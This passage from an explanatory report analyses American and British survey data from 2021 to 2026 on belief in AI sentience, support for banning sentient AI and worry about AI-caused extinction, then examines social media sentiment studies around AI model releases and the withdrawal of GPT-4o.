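The answers about 90% should be read with caution. The public's median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 25%, yet the median year given for a 90% chance that it will was 2075. Someone who gives "never" a 25% chance can't consistently name a year for 90%, because the chance can never exceed 75%. Respondents could not answer "never" when asked for a year, so many must have typed a date they did not believe in. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts too early, and suggest treating the numbers as a record of present attitudes rather than as predictions about technology.

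Differences in method may explain why AIMS respondents said five years, while the median respondent in Dreksler and colleagues' survey needed until 2050 to reach even odds. The AIMS figure leaves out "never" answers, and AIMS respondents give a single guess without being told how sure they should be. Some may give the earliest date that seems realistic to them, which would fit the 10% chance that both of Dreksler and colleagues' groups saw by 2030. Dreksler and colleagues also recruited their public sample from Prolific, whose users are less likely than other Americans to think AI is already sentient.

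### What did rise after 2021

While belief in sentient AI stayed flat, Americans came to expect more harm from AI. The share who agreed that AI may harm future generations rose from 69.2% in 2021 to 74.7% in 2023, and the share who agreed that it may harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%. The margin of error on each change is roughly 4 points, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The share expecting personal harm rose more, which suggests that the danger had started to feel less remote.

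When researchers compare many questions at once, however, some will appear to change by chance. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (*p* < 0.05). Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and averages between 2021 and 2023. Even if public opinion had not changed, we would expect about 93 × 0.05, or between four and five, of these comparisons to be significant.

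They therefore applied a correction that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. In its standard form, the researcher ranks all the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with a stricter threshold:

*p*ᵢ ≤ (*i*/93) × 0.05

The researcher finds the last position at which this holds and accepts every result up to that point. Nine of the 93 comparisons passed, including the increases in perceived threat, mind perception and the likelihood of sentient AI within a century. A tenth change would have needed a *p*-value of about 0.005 or lower, roughly a ninth of the usual 0.05 threshold.

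Support for a ban on developing sentient AI rose 3.8 points between 2021 and 2023, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points. The AIMS researchers test average answers on a seven-point scale, so they can also detect changes that don't show up in the percentages, such as people moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Because they made 92 other comparisons, they used a stricter threshold for significance than they would have used for this question alone.

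The small rise in 2023 may still have been real even though it failed the test. A correction of this kind reduces false alarms but also misses some real changes, so it helps to ask the question again. Support for the ban was 66% in 2024 and 69% in 2026. The total increase since 2021 is about 11 points, far more than chance would explain, and the 2023 rise now looks like the start of it.

The 2026 results also suggest that compassion for the machines is a poor explanation for the growth in support for a ban, although some people surely want one for that reason rather than out of fear. If compassion were behind the growth, concern for the machines should have grown as well, but it shrank. The share of respondents who agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 64% in 2026, and support for welfare standards to protect them fell from 59% to 51%. In 2026, 85% wanted AI to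 be subservient to humans.

In 2023, Pauketat and colleagues saw moral consideration for AI fall while perceived threat rose. They suggested that attention to the risks of AI might reduce sympathy for it. The fall was too small to be statistically significant at the time, but later figures give much stronger evidence of a decline. They do not prove that fear reduced sympathy, since both could have responded to something else, such as people's experience of AI at work.

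Press coverage of the same theme was starker. The summary of Gault's (2026) article, *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, was that the more people interact with AI, the more they dislike it. But people can expect harm from AI without hating it, and most Americans still think that a sentient AI would deserve respect. National averages also can't establish that contact with AI causes dislike, because they don't show whether the heaviest users are the people whose views have worsened. In the 2024 wave, people with more experiences with AIs perceived more threat, but those who read and watched more about AI perceived less.

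### Whether feelings would make an AI more dangerous

None of the AIMS threat items mentions sentience, so the rise in perceived threat can't show that people increasingly fear sentient machines. AIMS did test the effect of the word "sentient" on a moral question. Agreement that it is wrong to torture robots/AIs was 15.7 points higher when the statement described them as sentient than when it did not.

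The gap is a useful check on the whole series because it suggests that many respondents take "sentient" to mean a capacity to suffer, as the researchers intend. If they ignored the definition, or assumed that all AIs have feelings anyway, adding the word would make little difference. The word also made people more protective here, whereas in the Corion experiments its association with independence could make an AI seem threatening. A respondent may well have both reactions.

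Dreksler and colleagues came closer to measuring the fear itself by asking whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Among the public, 59% agreed and 14% disagreed, compared with 46% and 25% of AI researchers. Because the statement compares two kinds of AI, a respondent who considers all advanced AI equally dangerous has no reason to agree with it. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated the 59% somewhat. But respondents were divided on a companion statement, that AI with subjective experience would behave more morally towards humanity, so they were not agreeing with everything.

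Even this question does not fully separate an AI's feelings from its abilities. Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to match humans as a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. There was no task for which most AI researchers thought this. Someone who believes that experience adds abilities will naturally imagine the AI with experience as the more capable of the two, and may fear it for that reason. To rule this out, the question would have to state that both AIs can do exactly the same things.

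Thinking an AI more dangerous also did not lead most people to want it banned. In the same survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. Later that year, 57% of respondents to the AIMS question, who were recruited from the same platform, Prolific, supported a ban. Part of the gap arises because the AIMS percentages leave out people with no opinion. Counting only those who took a side in Dreksler and colleagues' survey raises support from 31% to 43%.

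The remaining 14 points may reflect the difference between "sentience" and "subjective experience", or the other statements respondents could agree with. Dreksler and colleagues showed each person seven statements, chosen at random from 14, about risks and what developers and governments should do. Several of the 14 were milder than a ban, and 66% of the public agreed that governments should pass regulation now. People who can express their unease by supporting regulation have less need to support a ban.

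## Worry about loss of control and human extinction, from 2023 to now

YouGov's extinction question shows how Americans' worry about AI causing human extinction has changed since April 2023. The AIMS threat items can't isolate this worry because they cover harm of any kind. In YouGov's polling, worry fell to its lowest recorded level at the end of 2024, then returned to roughly its starting level by spring 2026.

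| Date of poll | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 18% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 14% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 16% | 43% |
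| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 18% | 45% |

The late 2024 figure comes from Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which gives only the total. In March 2025, YouGov found that concern had changed little since December.

The dip remains when undecided people are excluded. Among respondents who gave an opinion, 53% were concerned in the first poll of April 2023, 48% that November, 43% in March 2025 and 54% in spring 2026. The share who were "not at all concerned" rose from 17% in April 2023 to 23% in YouGov's November poll, and had fallen to 16% by spring 2026.

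The level of concern is less certain than the trend. In the second poll of April 2023, YouGov first asked about human extinction from any cause, and 43% were concerned. It then asked about extinction from AI alone, and 46% were concerned, although anyone who fears that should also fear extinction in general. YouGov concluded that mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to express concern. If this effect is about the same size each time, it raises every result but doesn't change the trend.

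YouGov asked again in September 2026 and reported the answers by political leaning, with 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives concerned. If everyone else fell between those two groups, the national figure was at least 44%, so concern had probably not dropped much since spring and may well have risen. Quinnipiac University Poll, Politico and The Argument reported very different totals in 2026, but they asked different questions, so their results can't extend the series.

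### Testing the rise of 2025

Between March and June 2025, concern rose from 37% to 43%. To judge whether chance could explain this, we can compare the rise with its *standard error*, the typical size of the difference that two random samples would show if opinion had not changed. For two independent samples it is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

The March sample had 1,132 people, according to YouGov's survey report, and the June sample had 1,112 (YouGov (2025)). The standard error of the 6-point rise is therefore √(0.37 × 0.63/1,132 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,112), or about 2.1 percentage points. The rise is 2.9 times its standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 0.4% of the time.

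That calculation treats the polls as simple random samples, ignoring the weights. A design effect of 1.5 would multiply the standard error by √1.5, raising it to 2.5 points. The rise would then be 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 2% of the time.

Even a design effect of 1.5 is too low for these polls. The March weights had a standard deviation of 0.921, which implies a design effect of 1 + 0.921², or about 1.85. For comparison, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reports 1.67 for a survey of 1,320 people on AI. If the June poll's design effect was similar to March's, the rise has a standard error of 2.8 points and is 2.1 standard errors above zero. If opinion had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The rise is therefore still significant at the usual 5% level, but only narrowly.

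Because the published figures are rounded, the 37% could have been as high as 37.5% and the 43% as low as 42.5%. The rise before rounding could therefore have been as small as 5 points, which would fail the test with a standard error of 2.8 points.

The neighbouring polls settle the matter better than a finer calculation could. The two polls on either side of New Year 2025 average 36.5% among 2,242 people, and the next two average 44% among 2,211. That difference of 7.5 points is almost four standard errors, even with a design effect of 1.85. The same cautious assumption gives these results for the other changes in the series:

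| Change in concern | Points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to November 2023 | −3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| November 2023 to late 2024 | −7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Late 2024 to March 2025 | +1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| March to June 2025 | +6 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| June 2025 to spring 2026 | +2 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| April 2023 to spring 2026 | −1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

A ratio of about 2 or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall during 2024 and the recovery in 2025 both meet that threshold, but the small rise after June 2025 could be noise. The last row matters most for checking headlines, because a journalist could truthfully report that fear of extinction was growing by comparing spring 2026 with early 2025, or that it had not changed by comparing spring 2026 with April 2023.

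### The young became less worried first

Young adults were the most worried in April 2023. In YouGov's second poll that month, 60% of people under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 or over. Older Americans were also less concerned in YouGov's first poll, which was much larger.

By March 2025 the order had reversed. Among people under 30, 27% were concerned, the lowest share of any age group, compared with 35% of the oldest group. The March poll included 280 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points after accounting for weighting. The 2023 figure has a wider margin because the sample was smaller, but the 33-point fall is far too large to be explained by sampling error in either poll.

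Between those two polls, concern fell by 9 points nationally and by 33 points among people under 30, but it didn't fall among the oldest adults. If people under 30 make up about a fifth of adults, the drop among them lowered the national figure by nearly 7 points, so they may account for most of the decline.

It is unclear whether this reversal lasted. In August 2025, when YouGov asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction, 21% of those under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. Young people may have become worried again over the summer, or they may have considered AI a more likely cause than older people did without being worried about it.

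### A new political divide

For the first two years, fear of extinction from AI varied little with politics. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. In March 2025, the figures were 38% for Democrats, 38% for independents and 35% for Republicans. The margin of error on the gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 10 points, so the 3-point gap is not evidence that the parties differed overall.

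Surveys of related attitudes also found little or no political divide. Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that support for a pause in AI development did not vary with political identity. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in October 2025, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. Its model, which included politics and other personal traits, explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

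In September 2026, YouGov reported a 17-point gap in concern between liberals and conservatives. Concern had risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 and fallen by one point among conservatives. Even if each poll had included only 250 liberals, with a design effect of 1.65, the margin of error on the change among liberals would be about 11 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to sampling error.

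| Date | What respondents judged | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) |
| March 2025 | The same | 38% (Democrats) | 35% (Republicans) |
| August 2025 | AI among up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 12% (Democrats) | 18% (Republicans) |
| February–March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% (Democrats) | 37% (Republicans) |
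| September 2026 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) |

Only the 2023 and September 2026 rows compare the same groups on the same question. Many Democrats don't call themselves liberal, so the left-hand figures of 42%, 38% and 61% shouldn't be read as a single trend. The March 2025 row suggests that worry fell at first on both sides. If so, it later returned to its 2023 level among conservatives and rose well above that level among liberals.

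In the August 2025 row, by contrast, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name AI, but this may be because respondents could choose only three causes. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, and Democrats were also much more likely to choose a pandemic. After choosing those two, many Democrats had only one choice left for AI, nuclear war and every other cause.

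Signs of the split appeared before September. In March 2025, 29% of Republicans were "not at all concerned" about extinction from AI, compared with 16% of Democrats, although similar shares of both parties were worried. About a year later, YouGov found a 9-point gap between the parties on its question about "a technology". In the spring 2026 poll, 51% of Democrats expected AI to affect society negatively, up from 41% in March 2025, while the Republican figure rose only from 39% to 41%.

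The partisan divide extends beyond extinction to the risks of AI in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called these risks very serious, as did 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In March 2025, 34% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI tools at least weekly, but by the summer of 2026 YouGov described Republicans as more likely to use AI and more optimistic about its effects. Greater familiarity may have reassured Republicans, or people who were already at ease with AI may have started using it.

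The earlier findings of no political difference may well have been right at the time, but they cannot now support the claim that fear of AI is non-partisan. Clearer Thinking surveyed only 403 people, so it could have missed a modest gap, and it analysed an average of 16 concerns rather than extinction alone. Rethink Priorities asked its question more than three years before the September poll.

The split also affects how to read the national trend. If about a quarter of adults are liberals, a 19-point rise among them adds nearly 5 points to the national figure even if no one else changes their mind. A headline about growing fear among "Americans" could then describe a change in only one part of the public. Some people may also have started or stopped calling themselves liberal since 2023, so the 19-point rise may not come entirely from individuals becoming more afraid.

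### Britain since 2016

The baseline from before ChatGPT comes from Britain, where YouGov has asked people since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence", and in February 2022, 7% did. By the middle of 2023, the share had reached 17% (YouGov (2023)).

This 10-point rise is well outside the margin of error, which would be between 3 and 4 points for the difference between two polls of 1,000 people, each with a design effect of 1.5. AI was also the only cause on the list that more people chose in 2023 than 15 months earlier. It still came far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

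AI moved up Britons' list of possible causes of human extinction, but the share who thought an extinction event likely within their lifetime stayed at about 10%. Even so, support for government contingency plans against threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023.

In a separate British survey, YouGov asked what first came to mind about AI. For 17% it was the technology's apocalyptic potential, and for 52% it was everyday matters such as the effects on jobs and society.

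The rise of 2023 doesn't seem to have continued over the next two years. When YouGov asked the same question in nine Western countries in August 2025, no country's figure was above 16%, so Britain's was no higher than in 2023. The American low point came between these polls, and Britain may also have had a dip that they didn't catch. In September 2026 YouGov reported that Britons were increasingly worried about the impact of AI, but that is a broader worry and doesn't prove that fear of extinction rose too.

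### Expecting AI to surpass people

The polls don't support the idea that worry grew because more people came to expect AI to surpass human intelligence. In YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023), at least 57% of respondents thought AI already was, or was likely to become, more intelligent than people. The share was 60% in March 2025 (13% "already is" and 47% "likely") and 54% in spring 2026 (10% and 44%).

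Between the last two polls, the share who expected AI to become more intelligent than people fell by 6 points, while concern about extinction rose by 8. Both changes are at least slightly larger than two standard errors, so neither appears to be due to chance. The share who thought it "not likely at all" that AI would become more intelligent than people grew from 9% to 14%, during a year of rapid progress in AI.

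YouGov has also reported that twice as many Americans say computers are more intelligent than people as in 2022. That comparison starts before ChatGPT's release, so some or all of the rise may have happened before April 2023. The question is also about "computers", which people may consider intelligent because they do arithmetic quickly.

What people mean by "more intelligent" is probably quite limited. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, their comparisons of AI with human professionals varied widely by kind of work:

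| Kind of work | AI is better now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

More than half of the respondents thought AI was or would become more intelligent than people, but only about one in seven expected it to be better at running a business in ten years. Some may have expected AI to surpass people later than that. Others may think of intelligence as knowledge and calculation, which falls far short of superintelligence, and think running a business takes other talents.

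Gallup's results are similar. Between 2023 and 2026, Americans became less likely to say that AI does worse than people at driving a car (by 7 points), giving financial advice (6 points) and giving medical advice (5 points). But most of those who changed their minds now consider AI about equal to people. The share who say AI does better than people grew only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

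### Losing control by degrees

YouGov also asks about a form of loss of control less extreme than extinction, "a decline of human oversight in decision-making". The share of Americans who were very concerned about this rose from 47% in March 2025 to 57% in spring 2026, an increase of about three standard errors. Of the 15 possible effects of AI on YouGov's list, strong concern rose as much for only one other, worsening mental health problems.

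The share who were very or somewhat concerned about oversight hardly changed, going from 79% to 80%, but people who were already concerned had become more so. The usual combined figure does not show this increase.

The item describes people handing decisions to machines, which could happen without any AI resisting human control. A patient whose insurer lets software reject claims might be very concerned about oversight without ever thinking about extinction. The increase is evidence that people worry more about gradual loss of control, but it doesn't show that more people fear a machine that prevents them from switching it off.

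YouGov also changed the format slightly. In 2025 respondents rated all 15 effects, and in 2026 each person rated a random 10. A shorter list might change how people answer, but it would probably do so for every item, and strong concern about AI replacing jobs fell from 48% to 45%.

### Whether the fear follows the general mood

If the extinction series only reflected general unease about AI, it would rise and fall with broader attitudes toward AI. The two longest American data series on those attitudes show different trends.

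Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. The table shows both alongside YouGov's extinction question.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | YouGov: concerned about extinction |
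|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | 46% (April), 43% (November) |
| 2024 | 51% | – | 36% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 37% (March), 43% (June) |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 45% |

Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has stayed within 2 points of that level since. Fear of extinction in YouGov's polls fell by 10 points and recovered over the same years, so it moved independently of Pew's measure. Gallup's figure fell and rose again in a similar way.

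Pew's question may be too coarse to detect the later changes, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become far more alarmed and still give the same answer. For instance, while Pew's overall measure stayed flat, the share of adults who told Pew that AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup's question also has a middle option, equal harm and good, which 52% chose in 2026, but it has left people more room to change their answers.

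In its own polls, YouGov asked the same respondents both kinds of question, which allows a closer test. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% to 40%, while concern about extinction was almost unchanged. From March to June, expectations of a negative effect rose by 7 points and concern about extinction by 6. By spring 2026, the figures were 46% and 45%, both close to their June 2025 levels.

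Other worries about AI also rose in spring 2025. Between March and June, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings each grew by 5 points. Worries about jobs did not rise. About 35% of workers were concerned that they might lose their job or some of their hours or pay because of AI, the same as in 2023 and 2024, and the share who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

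People's descriptions of their feelings barely changed either. When YouGov asked in March 2025 which words described how they felt about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned" and 22% chose "scared". In spring 2026 the figures were 47% and 23%, although concern about AI causing the end of the human race had grown by 8 points.

Among young adults, the belief that AI is harmful and the worry that it will cause human extinction moved in opposite directions for a time. Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Over the first part of that period, YouGov found that the share worried about extinction fell from 60% to 27%. Many young people apparently came to see AI as bad for society but stopped worrying that it would kill everyone.

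Frequent users of AI are another group in which fear of extinction does not go along with general unease about AI. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Part of this difference may reflect age, since young people use AI more and were then more afraid of extinction. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, 13 points more than the public as a whole. Yet regular users tend to be the most hopeful about AI's effects. In June 2025, 51% of weekly users expected them to be positive for society and 27% negative. People can enjoy a technology and expect it to do good while still worrying that it might end in disaster, so a poll about general attitudes can't replace one about extinction.

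## What social media posts show

Researchers have analysed millions of posts on Reddit and Twitter (now X) to find out how the public feels about AI. Unlike survey respondents, the people who wrote these posts raised the subject themselves. The 2023 studies mostly found neutral or cheerful posts, at a time when almost half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. The posts and the polls were mostly about different things, so these findings conflict less than they seem to.

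### How researchers turn posts into percentages

Researchers start by choosing a platform and a list of keywords. In *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era*, Qi, Pan and colleagues (2023) searched Reddit for 14 terms, including "AI", "ChatGPT" and "large language model". A search like this misses posts that refer to AI only in other words, such as "the machines". It can also return irrelevant posts. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) searched for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and also found tweets about co-pilots in the ordinary sense.

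Researchers collect the posts and remove advertisements, duplicates and automated accounts. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, started with 462,980 tweets carrying the hashtag #ChatGPT and kept 314,645. They treated the most active 1% of users as bots, which may also have removed some real people who posted often. Platforms also limit what researchers can collect. Koonchanok and colleagues' data end in June 2023 because Twitter changed its access policy, while *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) used posts obtained through Reddit's official programme for researchers.

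The next step is *sentiment analysis*, in which a program labels each post positive, neutral or negative. Older programs look up emotional words in a dictionary and add up their scores. Newer ones are language models that are trained on labelled examples or follow written instructions. Koonchanok and colleagues labelled 1,000 tweets by hand and tested three programs on them. Averaged over the three labels, the dictionary program identified at most 51% of tweets correctly, while the best language model identified 68%. Random guessing would get about 33%. The researchers used the best model but warned that it probably counted too few tweets as negative.

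Even a correct sentiment label doesn't measure fear. For example, someone might write, "This chatbot fixed my code in seconds. Brilliant! In ten years nobody will be able to switch it off." A program that looks for emotional words would probably find "Brilliant" and label the post positive, missing the fear of losing control. The same program might label a joke negative, such as "The chatbot put pineapple on my pizza. We are all doomed."

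Sentiment analysis programs make similar mistakes with real posts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Public sentiment analysis and topic modeling regarding ChatGPT in mental health*, checked 100 Reddit posts by hand and found that their program had labelled 82 correctly. It wrongly labelled as neutral a post about experts who worry that people are confiding in a biased chatbot.

Some researchers score posts on several emotional scales. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, scored posts for valence (how pleasant the feeling is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control the person feels). Fear and sadness are both unpleasant, but fear is usually more intense, so the arousal score can help tell them apart.

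Researchers use a *topic model*, which groups posts with similar content, to find out what people are discussing. A common one, BERTopic, converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, looks for clusters of similar posts, and lists the words that set each cluster apart. Researchers then use those words to name each cluster. Many posts belong to no cluster, including 49% of the tweets in Koonchanok and colleagues' study.

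Category names can be misleading. Cai and colleagues called one cluster "fear", but its typical words included "gun", "shooting" and "government", and the people posting worried that powerful AI could become as easy to get as firearms. They feared what people would do with AI rather than AI developing a will of its own. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) separates "Fear" from "Existential Risk" in its analysis of Twitter vocabulary, but the "Existential Risk" group contains "utopia" as well as "wipe out", so some of the people using those words may be optimists.

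Finally, researchers check the program's labels against human judgement, which is itself uncertain. Two of Qi and colleagues' researchers independently labelled 200 comments and measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of comments on which they agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Their kappa was 0.63. If they would have agreed on 40% of comments by chance, they actually agreed on 0.4 + 0.63 × 0.6, or about 78%, and disagreed about the mood of the other 22%.

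### The cheerful posts of 2023

Qi and colleagues collected 33,912 comments written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023 in 388 Reddit communities. Their topic model found 232 topics. The largest was "Consciousness and Intelligence of AI", with 1,488 comments, or about 4% of the total. The choice of communities probably helped make this topic the largest, because one comment in five came from r/singularity, a forum about the idea that technological progress will one day run beyond human control.

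The consciousness topic also leaned negative, as did four others among the ten largest. Qi and colleagues counted a topic as leaning negative if it made up a larger share of all negative comments than of all positive ones. A topic can therefore lean negative even if it has more positive comments than negative ones. For example, if Reddit users wrote 20,000 positive comments and 10,000 negative ones, a topic with 800 of the positive comments (4%) and 500 of the negative ones (5%) would lean negative.

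The negative comments weren't necessarily fearful either. Qi and colleagues give the example of someone who doubted that GPT-4 understands anything and called AI "just another marketing buzzword". Complaining that people overrate AI is almost the opposite of fearing that it is conscious. Comments on the topic of artificial general intelligence, which is closer to the fear of being surpassed, leaned positive.

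Koonchanok and colleagues analysed Twitter posts from 5 December 2022 to 10 June 2023 and found that 35% were positive, 46% neutral and 19% negative. The negative share fell from 21.75% in December to 13.94% in June. Miyazaki and colleagues studied about 3 million tweets from January 2019 to March 2023 and found that people in most occupations wrote more positively about generative AI than about other topics. They noted that this seemed to conflict with media reports that people were terrified.

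The topics of the tweets explain most of the conflict with the polls. Apart from general remarks about ChatGPT, the most common topics in Koonchanok and colleagues' study were education, Google's rival chatbot Bard, search engines, OpenAI, marketing and cybersecurity. A teacher who tweets a lesson plan made with ChatGPT is judging a tool, whereas YouGov asked about the future of humanity. If 100 people each wrote ten tweets about ChatGPT, and half of them feared extinction but mentioned it in only one tweet each, a poll would show that 50% were afraid, but only 5% of the tweets would mention that fear.

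A change in who is posting can also look like a change in opinion. Miyazaki and colleagues found that tweets about AI in general became more positive in early 2023, mainly because cryptocurrency enthusiasts had started adding AI hashtags to their posts. Cai and colleagues found the opposite trend in 18,315 posts about ChatGPT and mental health from the r/ChatGPT community. Positive posts outnumbered negative ones until March 2023, but by August almost half were negative. Neither trend shows whether the public had become more afraid of sentient AI.

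### Posts before and after a new model

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, August 2026) covers a much longer period on Reddit. It uses 668,063 posts from 20 communities devoted to AI products, written between October 2022 and December 2025, to examine how the mood changed around 35 releases of new AI models.

For each release they compared two periods of equal length, one just before the release date and one starting on it. The length depended on how often the company released models, so that neighbouring releases would overlap less. It was 46 days for OpenAI, 55 for Anthropic, 104 for Google, 131 for xAI, 25 for DeepSeek and 64 for Meta. The researchers kept only posts that mentioned a single model, and a language model labelled each post's attitude to the AI system. The change in negative posts is then

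(negative posts after ÷ all posts after) − (negative posts before ÷ all posts before).

The "before" posts are about the company's earlier models. The table shows ten of the releases, with changes in percentage points.

| Release | Company | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share | Change in negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 5,460 | 6,725 | −0.9 | −3.6 |
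| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2,264 | 3,879 | −1.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7,588 | 9,106 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 5,149 | 4,909 | +3.1 | −4.3 |
| Claude 4 | Anthropic | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Claude 4.1 | Anthropic | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 3,745 | 2,920 | +1.4 | −7.2 |
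| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 119 | 2,253 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

The overall shift in mood was statistically significant for every release in the table except GPT-4o. It was significant for 17 of all 35 releases, compared with about two expected by chance alone. In a test of the labelling program on 150 posts, people labelled 42 as negative, while the program's published error rates imply that it labelled about 51 as negative. If the program makes the same mistakes before and after a release, they distort the measured change in mood less than the mood measured at any one time.

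A shift can also come from new people joining the discussion. Posts about DeepSeek's models increased nineteenfold after the release of R1, so most of the "after" posts probably came from people who had not written about DeepSeek before. Other events can also fall within the same period. In the weeks after Claude 4.1's release, for example, Anthropic acknowledged a fault in the model and introduced weekly usage limits.

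Rahimzadeh and colleagues used a language model to sort the posts by theme. After GPT-5 came out, the themes that grew most were declining performance (up 9.3 points), disappointment after the hype (8.8), the sense of a downgrade (7.4), removed features (6.8) and inconsistent behaviour (5.9). The share of posts with concerns about trust and safety fell by 3.3 points. People were angry that the product had become worse or that a favourite version was gone, and these figures show no sign that they had become more afraid of losing control of AI.

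Complaints about other models were similar. New users of DeepSeek R1 ran into errors and outages, and some objected to its censorship. Grok 3 users complained about its reliability and argued about the politics of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Claude 4 was received well, largely because its release made Claude Code, a programming tool, widely available. Posts that described Claude as having human-like consciousness, emotions or personality also became more common, by 3.4 points, so this perception did not coincide with more hostility.

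The method could easily have missed fear, though. The researchers instructed the labelling program to class speculation and jokes as neutral unless the post's author also reported a good or bad experience with the AI. The invented post about a chatbot that nobody can switch off would probably count as positive, because its author was pleased with the code. The researchers generated their themes by asking how people "perceive and use" language models, which favours everyday experience. One theme combines treating an AI as sentient, as human-like and as autonomous, so a rise in that theme could not be attributed to one belief.

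Comparison with polls confirms that negative posts are a poor measure of fear. Posts about OpenAI's models became less negative in the 46 days after GPT-4's release in March 2023, even though the pause letter and YouGov's first polls on extinction came out in that period. The posts then grew steadily more negative until GPT-4o appeared in May 2024, while concern about extinction in YouGov's polls was falling.

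### Mourning a withdrawn chatbot

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Some protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. Two researchers read every post rather than relying on a program to recognise emotions.

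About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Some people wrote that the model had a "soul", gave it a name or said they were grieving for a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions in Japanese, including one from someone who had cried all morning.

These posts are more relevant to AI consciousness than complaints about slow software are, but they rarely make clear what the writer believes. A person can mourn a model without thinking that it has feelings, just as people mourn a café that closes. Lai also warns that people write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. Those who did believe GPT-4o had feelings were afraid of losing it, and they directed their anger at OpenAI.

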